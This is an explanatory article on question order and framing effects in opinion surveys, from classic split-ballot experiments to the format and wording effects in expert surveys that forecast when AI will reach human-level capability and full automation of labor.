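# Question order and framing effects in expert surveys about AI

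## What are question order and framing effects, and how strong is the evidence for them?

Question order and framing effects are changes in survey answers caused by the questionnaire rather than by differences in what respondents know or believe. A question order effect occurs when asking the same questions in a different order produces different answers. It is a type of context effect, in which surrounding material changes the answer to a question. This material is usually earlier questions, but sometimes an introduction or a task the respondent has just finished. A framing effect is a difference between the answers to two wordings or formats that ask for logically the same thing. For example, people choose differently after reading "ninety patients in a hundred survive this operation" than after reading "ten in a hundred die", although both statements carry the same information. Pollsters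 have measured such effects since the 1940s, mostly in samples of the general public. Surveys of AI researchers are also susceptible, because they ask for dates and probabilities that many respondents will not have worked out beforehand.

The standard way to test for these effects is a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different wording or question order. Because the groups differ only by chance, a difference in answers too large for chance must come from the questionnaire. Comparing two ordinary polls can't support that inference, since they reach different people at different times. Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that nobody can look up a respondent's true opinion, so the experiment can test whether two versions agree but usually can't show which is better. The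 same limit applies to forecasts until the date they concern, because they can't be checked against the outcome before then.

### Reporters, unions and abortion

The best-known question order effect comes from a 1948 poll in which Americans were asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send news home, and whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters on the same terms. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 37% would admit them, compared with 73% when it came second (Stark, Silber and colleagues, *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, 2018). Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect in the same direction, with support rising from roughly half to nearly three quarters (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981).

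Schuman and Presser put this down to a norm of even-handedness. People who meet the Communist question first answer from their feelings about communism. People who have just demanded entry for American reporters notice that it would be unfair to refuse the other side. The pressure works in reverse too: having refused Communist reporters, people become less willing to demand access for Americans. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, broke the answers down and found this second shift only among the refusers. About 22% of them wanted access for American reporters if they had dealt with the Communist question first, against 40% in the other order. (The comparison is a little untidy, because the order also changes who ends up among the refusers.)

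Other question pairs show the same effect. In a 1947 Gallup poll, support for letting businesses spend money on election campaigns rose from 13% to 24% when the question followed one about labor unions, while support for union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the business question came first. Smith (1982) reports in *Conditional Order Effects* that 43% of Americans strongly favored a year of compulsory national service for young men when that question came first, and 33% when it followed a question about young women.

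Schuman and Presser's abortion experiment is harder to explain. They asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and whether a woman should be able to get one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In 1979, 60.7% said yes to the question about the married woman when it came first, and 48.1% when it came second. Answers to the defect question barely changed (84% and 83%), so asking it first widened the gap between answers to the two questions.

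One explanation is subtraction. Respondents who have already answered about birth defects assume that the next question concerns other reasons, so they exclude defect cases from it. The rival explanation is perceptual contrast. Not wanting another child seems a weaker reason next to a serious defect than it would alone, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Two findings count against subtraction. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith also notes that people who opposed abortion even for birth defects showed the same drop of about 13 points, though they had no approved reason to subtract. That subgroup had only about 50 people in each order, so it is weak evidence by itself. Smith suggests a third possibility, that the defect question changes how respondents interpret the other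 one. On its own, "does not want any more children" suggests many possible circumstances, but after a question about a specific medical reason, respondents take it to mean only a wish to avoid another child.

### Do the classic effects replicate?

Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues reran the business/union and abortion question pairs, but not the reporter pair. They used 14 probability samples from 12 countries, with 25,640 people in all.

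The even-handedness explanation predicts that answers will shift only where people favor one side to begin with, since otherwise there is no favoritism to correct. Respondents favored one side in seven of the 11 samples that got the business/union pair, and the predicted shift appeared in all of those except Iceland. It appeared in none of the four samples whose respondents rated the two sides alike. In Denmark and Taiwan, where respondents favored businesses, support for union spending rose when the question about businesses came first. These results are much better evidence for the mechanism than another American replication would have been, although the American effect also replicated, at about five points in each direction.

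Support for the married woman's abortion fell after the defect question in every sample except Japan's, by 3 points in Sweden and by about 21 in both German samples, though the drop in one of the two American samples was just short of statistical significance. Contrast doesn't easily explain the results in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. People there supported abortion equally for both reasons when each question came first, so there should have been no contrast between the two, yet support still fell by up to 11 points. Smith's redefinition account explains this better. People may interpret the married woman's reasons generously when her question comes first, and more narrowly after the defect question. The evidence for the abortion effect is strong, but its cause is still uncertain.

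Question order changed the overall levels of the answers but left the differences between countries mostly unchanged. Countries ranked nearly the same under either order, with correlations between .91 and .99 for the four questions. Schuman and Presser had proposed this as a general pattern for comparisons between groups, but Kalton and Schuman warn against relying on it uncritically, because it has failed for some opinion questions.

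### How an earlier question gets into a later answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) supplied the model that organizes most of these findings. A respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and selects a response. An earlier question can affect any of these four stages.

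Earlier questions most easily influence how people interpret a question when its topic is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, which was before Congress but which few had heard of. Support was 12.5% when neutral questions came first and 27.5% when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, apparently because people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. There was no such rise when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. In a parallel test with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was.

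Earlier questions can also affect what people retrieve from memory. People answer from a sample of their beliefs about a subject, and that sample is likely to include whatever came to mind recently. Respondents who had answered four questions on women's rights supported legal abortion more than those who had answered four on traditional values, and a group given neutral questions fell in between. Respondents did not need the earlier questions to understand what abortion was. The effect was also clearest when the earlier questions were scattered, the reverse of the Monetary Control Bill result, which suggests a separate process.

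At the judgment stage, an earlier question can supply a rule, as in the reporter experiment, or a standard of comparison. At the last stage, reporting, people fit their judgment to the answer scale and sometimes edit it. People who notice that two questions are related may adjust their second answer to agree with the first. Others, after giving several answers on one side of an issue, may give one on the other side to avoid looking extreme.

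The direction of an effect therefore depends on how the respondent uses the earlier material. An answer can move towards that material, which is called assimilation, or away from it, which is called contrast. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, with colleagues, developed a rule for predicting which will occur. To answer a question, people form a temporary picture of what they are judging. Material from an earlier question pulls the answer towards itself if they include it in the picture. If they exclude it, the answer can move away, either because they use the material as a standard of comparison or simply because the picture now lacks it. In one Strack and Schwarz experiment described by Tourangeau and Rasinski, people who had briefly recalled happy past events rated their present lives as less happy than people who had recalled unhappy ones. When others recalled such events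 vividly and in detail, the memories affected their mood and the ratings moved the other way.

The rule also helps explain conflicting results about happiness. In Schuman and Presser's data, fewer people called themselves very happy overall when a question about their marriage came first. Smith found the opposite in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Among those with very happy marriages, 56% called themselves very happy overall after the marriage question and 48% before it. Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, deliberately produced both patterns. The correlation between marital and general satisfaction was .32 when the general question came first and .67 when the marriage question did. It dropped to .18 when a one-sentence introduction presented the two questions as a pair, presumably because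 respondents then took the general question to mean the rest of their lives.

Researchers can more easily use such rules to explain a result than to predict one. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect assimilation when a topic is unfamiliar, and contrast when the earlier items are extreme or when thoughtful respondents notice the connection and discount it. They also concede that several published effects had failed to replicate or had reversed direction when retested.

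### How common are they?

The famous experiments are poor evidence of how common these effects are, because researchers chose those questions expecting an effect or after finding one by accident. A fairer test uses questions for which the surrounding items happened to vary. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, describes the first such test, which Schuman and Presser carried out on a 1971 survey in Detroit. Experiments early in that questionnaire had changed what came before 113 later attitude items. Eight of the 113 differed significantly between versions, about two more than expected by chance, and Schuman and Presser judged three of the eight to be real.

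Smith then did the same with the General Social Survey, whose 1988 and 1989 editions gave random thirds of the sample different sets of questions. Smith compared 502 variables in 1988 and 442 in 1989. After adjustment for the sampling design, about 3% differed significantly in each year, less than the 5% expected by chance. Smith also checked whether each difference ran the same way in other years and had a plausible source in the preceding questions. Eleven or twelve questions met both conditions. For example, people expressed less trust in others after three questions about crime control.

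Answers to a question picked at random from a long survey are thus unlikely to depend much on its position. However, context effects usually occur between related questions, and most pairs in a general survey are unrelated. Even related questions placed close together often show no effect, as Kalton and Schuman note, but the risk is concentrated among them. Comparing totals can also hide shifts in opposite directions, which partly cancel out. Smith found that asking about social alienation lowered confidence in major companies overall. Confidence fell by 23 points among people in the middle of the alienation scale but rose by about 11 points among the least alienated.

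Question order can also affect answers to factual questions. When the US National Crime Survey put a set of attitude questions about crime before its main questions for a random half of adults, that half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes. Kalton and Schuman took this as a warning that answers to an identical question in two surveys may not be comparable if the rest of the questionnaire differs.

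### Does expertise protect?

There is good theoretical reason to think expertise might reduce order effects. Tourangeau and Rasinski predict less assimilation among experts, whose beliefs about their subject are tightly connected and come to mind reliably whatever the previous question was, but they did not test this. General education does not reliably protect against order effects. Stark and colleagues ran 100 tests of whether schooling changed the size of their two order effects, and five were significant, as would be expected by chance. Pooling all the samples did suggest a slightly weaker order effect on the abortion question among the more educated.

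Education is a poor measure of expertise, so studies of trained groups are better evidence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order shifted all three groups' answers by similar amounts, and even affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. The effects were no smaller for these participants, or for philosophers who claimed expertise on the very issue or said they had held a stable view beforehand. Barbara McNeil and colleagues found a similar framing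 effect in medicine in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). Participants found surgery for lung cancer more attractive when the outcomes were described as chances of living instead of chances of dying, and physicians were about as susceptible as patients.

None of these people were forecasting technology, so the results carry over to AI researchers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close in one respect. Expertise should help most when experts already have an answer to retrieve, and researchers who know how to train a neural network don't thereby have a probability in mind for an event decades away. Tourangeau and Rasinski observe that many of the largest context effects come from questions that make people form a judgment on the spot, such as predicting how often something will happen.

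### The surveys of AI researchers

The main body of evidence on AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs under Katja Grace. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when machines will reach various milestones and what the consequences might be. The 2016 survey went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 survey used the same conferences and received 738 replies (17%). In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues and received 2,778 replies (15%). AI Impacts randomly assigned many of the questions and, for some, also randomized the version, so that one group gave probabilities for fixed years while another gave years for fixed probabilities.

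## Why do AI researchers give later dates when the question fixes the year?

In ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will be until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they see three future dates and give the probability of the milestone by each. The most widely quoted milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For HLMI, the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) uses dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (Other milestones get 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in 2016, and later surveys kept it for consistency.)

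AI researchers give later dates when the question fixes the years than when it fixes the probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away.

### One curve, read in two directions

Both formats ask about a person's cumulative probability curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. F(t) can't fall as t grows. The fixed-years format supplies t and asks for F(t), while the fixed-probabilities format supplies a probability and asks for the t at which the curve reaches it. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace,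 Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) describes the two formats as logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the curve.

The same reasoning applies to the median of a group. Suppose the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years. Then half the group think HLMI has at least an even chance of arriving within 20 years. If asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, that half would answer 50% or more, so the median answer would be 50%. Means don't carry over like this, because a few very large answers can dominate them. Since AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, the medians of the two groups should agree apart from chance differences.

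They don't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw medians for HLMI in 2023:

| Chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | not reached |

The same population of researchers gives HLMI either a 50% or a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years, depending on the question format. At the two probability levels where both columns have an entry, the fixed-years date is twice as far away. Researchers who answered the same question differed by more than this gap. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have an even chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years.

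The 2016 survey showed a gap in the same direction, with weaker statistical evidence. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each respondent's 50% date for HLMI on the format and on region, seniority, citations and gender. The coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34, which means those respondents gave about 29% fewer years than comparable people in the fixed-years group (e^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). With a standard error of 0.17, the plausible range runs from almost no difference to about half as many years. These figures assume that the coefficient is the whole difference between formats. The paper mentions standardizing its inputs, and if that rescaled the format variable, the true difference could be larger or smaller. The difference by region was greater, with respondents who had studied in North America giving nearly three times as many years as those who had studied in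 Asia.

Non-experts show the effect too. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) mentions that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also tended to give later dates for fixed-year questions when they tried out the survey questions.

### How the published date blends the two formats

The headline result of the 2023 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, combines answers from both groups. Each respondent gives three points, and the analysts fit a curve to them using the gamma distribution, which has an adjustable shape and time scale. They choose the shape and scale that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Then they average the probabilities from everyone's curves for each future year. The published date is the year in which this average crosses 50%.

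The 2023 average included 875 people from the fixed-probabilities group and 837 from the fixed-years group. The first group's curve crosses 50% after 17 years, in about 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in about 2057. By 2047 the first curve is well above 50%, the second is still below it, and their average is 50%. The even split is reasonable when nobody knows which format to trust, but the date depends on it. If AI Impacts had sent three quarters of its respondents the fixed-probabilities format, the headline date would have been some years earlier without any researcher changing their mind.

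The curve fitting matters less. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not three, and Adamczewski found that the fit was very poor for more than 15% of answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski attributes this to the squared-error rule, which treats a gap of a few percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 100%. But replacing both the rule and the curve family barely changed the group result. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a dissertation, also gives the original method some independent support. It found that least-squares fitting was among the choices that gave the most accurate individual forecasts, and that gamma curves matched people's judgments more closely than exponential ones.

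Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean makes a larger difference. Adamczewski found that the median curve starts lower and finishes higher, so it seems to show more certainty about when HLMI will arrive.

### Are changes between surveys real?

The published date fell 13 years, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 17-year format effect doesn't make this change meaningless, because both surveys used both formats in about equal shares. If a format adds years in both surveys, most of that bias cancels out when the two dates are compared.

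Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked this by comparing only people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities format. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers. The time to an even chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and about one of those years is the time between the surveys. The fixed-years answers don't allow such a direct test, because "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each survey.

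The longer comparison with 2016 also shows forecasts moving earlier in both formats. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median time to an even chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years rose from 10% to 30%. Similarly, country rankings stayed stable in Stark and colleagues' order experiments.

Surveys that use the same question format can still differ in other ways. Adding venues in 2023 seems to have had little effect, because HLMI dates from researchers there differed from the others by only about a quarter of a year. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports changes to the order and flow of the questions. Holding the format constant would not remove a context effect from those changes, although the effect would have to be large to produce a 12-year drop by itself.

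Earlier surveys of HLMI dates by other organizations generally used fixed probabilities, so the comparable ESPAI figure is the fixed-probability one, about 2040. Even that comparison is imperfect because the definitions differ. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results.

### What causes the gap?

Some of the 2016 medians allow a direct test of the proposed explanations, because a date given by the fixed-probabilities group happens to match one that the fixed-years group saw. The table shows the chance each group gave that machines could do the job by that date:

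| Milestone and date | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver, 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver, 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson, 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon, 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon, 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher, 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 50% | 30% |

One possible explanation is that people who are unsure of a probability write something close to 50%. That would flatten the fixed-years curve by lowering high probabilities and raising low ones. This fits the truck driver rows, where the answers don't differ at 50% and the fixed-years answer is lower at 90%. But it can't explain why the answer for surgeons falls from 10% to 5%, or why the answer for AI researchers falls from 50% to 10%, since both move away from 50%.

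Overconfidence would produce almost the same pattern, and it fails as an explanation in the same places. People asked for a 10% date and a 90% date may put them too close together. That would make the fixed-probabilities curve too steep, so the two curves would cross near the middle and the fixed-years group would give earlier dates at the low end. For HLMI, the fixed-years group gave later dates there in both 2016 and 2023.

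Respondents might also anchor on the dates in the question, treating 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about the sensible range, as experiments on economic beliefs have found that the intervals offered to people influence their answers. For a distant milestone, though, anchoring should make forecasts earlier. The fixed-probabilities group put an even chance of automating AI research 50 years away, so a list of dates ending at 50 should have led the other group to give earlier forecasts, but its forecasts were much later.

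The effect is less consistent for the 32 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For 15 of them, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 50% chance was exactly ten years away. The fixed-years group gave less than 50% at ten years for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three. Levermore (2023) checked ten tasks, found later forecasts in only five, and disputes AI Impacts' description of the effect as consistent. The effect is much more regular at high probabilities. For six tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 90% chance was exactly ten years away, but the fixed-years group gave only 40% to 70% at ten years. Flattening of the curve could account for most of the results for these narrower tasks, but explaining the results for distant milestones requires something else that makes the whole curve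 later.

Misreading could contribute, because some respondents seem to have treated the three fixed-years answers as shares that should add up to 100%. A person who expects a 20% chance in the first decade, 30% in the second and 50% after that should write 20%, 50% and 100%, but might write 20%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a much later forecast. In 2023 the analysts removed 117 answers that added up to 100%, from 67 people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. They would have missed anyone who made the same mistake but always wrote rising numbers. However, this mistake doesn't change the first answer, so it can't explain a gap at ten years.

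The wording of the fixed-probabilities question may also play a part. Asking how many years it will take for the probability to reach 90% assumes that it will. Doubters can write "never", which the analysts convert to 100 million years, but they have to think of it themselves. In the fixed-years format, they only have to write a low number. This would make fixed-years forecasts later at every point on the curve, as the HLMI medians are. The explanation also fits the smaller gap among optimists, since the most optimistic 15% expected an even chance within 7 years in the fixed-probabilities group and within 10 years in the fixed-years group. This is only a conjecture, because ESPAI didn't vary that part of the wording.

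The wider forecasting literature doesn't settle the matter. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite two studies, by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore (2013) and by Wallsten and colleagues (2016), as documenting differences between the formats. But AI Impacts (2017), in a note last updated in 2020, calls the evidence for a bias towards later dates "modest" and says it had not seen this bias elsewhere.

### Which format is more accurate?

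The people who ran the surveys don't know why. In 2018 Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" on the question, so they averaged across the formats.

The best available test is the set of narrow tasks from 2016, but only the fixed-probabilities answers seem to have been scored. In February 2023 Levermore judged which tasks had become feasible and gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. When Levermore multiplied all the dates by 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.27. Dividing them by 1.5 gave 0.29.

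The first of these adjustments roughly imitates the fixed-years format, so the result slightly favors fixed probabilities. It is fragile because Levermore counted forecasts up to 5.5 years after the survey and rounded each down to the nearest stated probability. Four tasks had a median 50% date exactly five years away. Lengthening those forecasts by more than a tenth moves all four past the cutoff and lowers their probabilities from 50% to 10%.

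Levermore could not score the fixed-years answers because the earliest of them concerned 2026. Those ten-year dates have now passed, but the answers are still hard to score because the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in under a year, whether or not any lab tried. Levermore's rule allows a year for the public demonstration, so the evidence won't be complete under that rule until mid-2027.

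Even a full scoring could mislead. The fixed-probabilities group gave six tasks a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years: phone banking, StarCraft, half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, folding laundry, sorting long lists and answering factual questions. Levermore counted two of the six as achieved by early 2023. If all six proved feasible, the fixed-probabilities medians would score 0.01 and the fixed-years medians about 0.25, where lower is better. If only three did, fixed probabilities would do worse than fixed years, at 0.41. The format with earlier dates therefore scores better only when progress is fast, and a better score in one fast decade wouldn't show that it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the things given a 90% chance actually happen.

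It is uncertain whether forecasts generally run late. The research group Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two AI benchmarks, too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high on a coding test (88% against 81%). It was far too low on the combined revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). These were one-year forecasts from people who expected rapid progress, half of whom thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, so they are weak evidence of how accurately typical researchers forecast over decades.

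A more recent example does suggest that experts' forecasts are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the spring 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

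### Asking first whether it will happen

In the same LEAP wave, panelists gave a date for an AI event in a format that did not assume it would happen. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this *if it happens*. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

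The 2050 date is the point by which experts give AGI a 50% chance if it arrives this century, and they put a 20% chance on it not doing so. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% around 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Someone with exactly these beliefs would write about 31 years beside 50% in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, but a headline taken from the LEAP question would make the same person's forecast look seven years earlier.

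Even after this correction, the LEAP date can't be compared directly with ESPAI's 2047. LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI because it only has to handle non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labor. But the LEAP question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

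## How far do wording and earlier questions move forecasts of full automation?

ESPAI also asks when machines will be able to do every job, a milestone called full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, researchers' combined answers gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI, although the two milestones sound almost the same. HLMI is about every *task*, while FAOL arrives when, for any *occupation*, unaided machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions tell respondents to think about what is feasible, not what people will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys:

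| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much smaller at low probabilities. The 2023 forecasts put a 10% chance of HLMI at 2027 and of FAOL at 2037. Adamczewski puts the dates for an 80% chance at 2110 and 2843.

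The gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't create it. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 70 years for FAOL and 20 years for HLMI, and at least 85% of the HLMI answers were under 70 years. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 2% for FAOL and 30% for HLMI.

The answers are also in the wrong order, with FAOL expected later than HLMI. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The FAOL wording is even slightly easier to satisfy, since it only requires that the machines *could be built*.

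### What else differed between the questions

Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast when that would happen. The HLMI question had no such sequence before it, but it included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which the FAOL question did not.

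The instruction probably explains little of the gap. The combined HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while the FAOL forecast reaches only 20% by 2051. If the two milestones were the same and the gap came entirely from respondents' worries about disruption, the chance of FAOL by about 2050 would be at least 50% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For that to be as low as 20%, the chance of no disruption could be at most 40%. Respondents would have to think a major disruption to science before mid-century is more likely than not, which seems implausibly gloomy.

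The job questions are a more promising explanation. Someone who has just named one of the last jobs to be automated, and put its automation 80 years away, can't consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. This would be an order effect, specifically assimilation. Thinking about jobs one by one can also make full automation look distant even if no single job seems very hard to automate. If ten jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten are is only 35%. In reality the chances would be linked, because an advance that automates one job would help with others. But the calculation shows why someone who goes through a list might be more cautious than someone who imagines a single very capable machine.

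If this is the cause, the FAOL answers aren't necessarily the distorted ones. The date when all jobs can be automated depends on the hardest job to automate, so asking people to think of that job first may improve their answers. HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but the question doesn't prompt respondents to think of it.

The 2016 results suggest that the last-job question can't fully explain the later dates for full automation. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median date for an even chance of automating AI research was ten years later than the one for HLMI, so respondents expected machines to automate this one occupation later than they expected machines that could do everything. If the 2016 questionnaire followed the same order as the 2023 one, respondents gave their dates for AI research before they were asked to think of a last job.

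Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people more cautious. AI researchers spend much of their time on tasks with a defined input and a score, and "every task" may call these to mind. "Occupation" may suggest a person at work who deals with colleagues, notices problems and takes responsibility for the outcome. This is a framing effect if respondents would agree on reflection that those things are tasks too. But if they would still say that a job is more than its tasks, the two questions mean different things to them and the two dates don't conflict.

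### Why the surveys can't settle it

If the job questions cause the gap between HLMI and FAOL dates, FAOL dates should be earlier when respondents don't answer those questions first, and HLMI dates should be later when they do. If the wording causes the gap, moving the job questions should make little difference, but the gap should shrink once respondents notice that doing every task includes doing every job. If respondents see a real difference between tasks and occupations, the gap should remain even after they notice this.

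ESPAI can't test these predictions because the wording, the job questions and the instruction all changed together, so comparing the two groups shows only their combined effect. Repeating the survey didn't separate these effects because the three questionnaires were very similar. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. It would need eight versions of the survey, with each of the two wordings appearing with and without the job questions, and with and without the instruction. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions together, enough for about 310 per version. Separating a framing effect from a difference in meaning would be harder. Researchers could ask the same people both questions, but putting two questions side by side can lead people to look for a difference between them, as happened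 with marital and general happiness.

Another part of the 2023 survey gives limited support to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how far their own research area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median time remaining would be 19 years, which is close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far from the 93-year forecast for FAOL. But these estimates cover each area separately, and full automation depends on the slowest area.

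Survey designers can also avoid the problem by defining occupations in terms of tasks. In its spring 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This leaves less room for disagreement about what automating a job means, but it also excludes the hardest tenth of the tasks, which FAOL respondents may have been thinking about.

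### One date or two?

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers, giving each equal weight. The pooled forecast is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The main argument for pooling is that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and if they are given two, they can pick the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that articles citing the survey mostly leave out the later FAOL date. Adamczewski also points out that AI Impacts already averages over the two date formats, so anyone who refuses on principle to combine different framings would have to split the HLMI date as well.

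Grace and colleagues report the two dates separately in their paper's abstract. If tasks and occupations mean different things to respondents, the pooled date of 2073 does not correspond to either question they were asked. The pooled forecast also looks more certain than it should. It takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone and nearly 800 for FAOL in the original analysis. Combining two groups that disagree this much would normally widen the range. It narrows here because Adamczewski also replaced the mean of the individual forecasts with the median, a choice he reports "very low" confidence in.

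Quoting both 2047 and 2116 seems better than quoting only one or pooling them, because the size of the gap shows how little readers can rely on a single date. Adamczewski advises avoiding a single year where possible and giving at least two points on the curve.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

The gap between HLMI and FAOL later came up in a dispute about LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) asked panelists about three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher, but slowly and with occasional human help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms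 every freelance software engineer. The moderate scenario lies in between.

The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) mainly objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option to say so, and the available options could have led the others to treat substantial progress as the minimum to expect. Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

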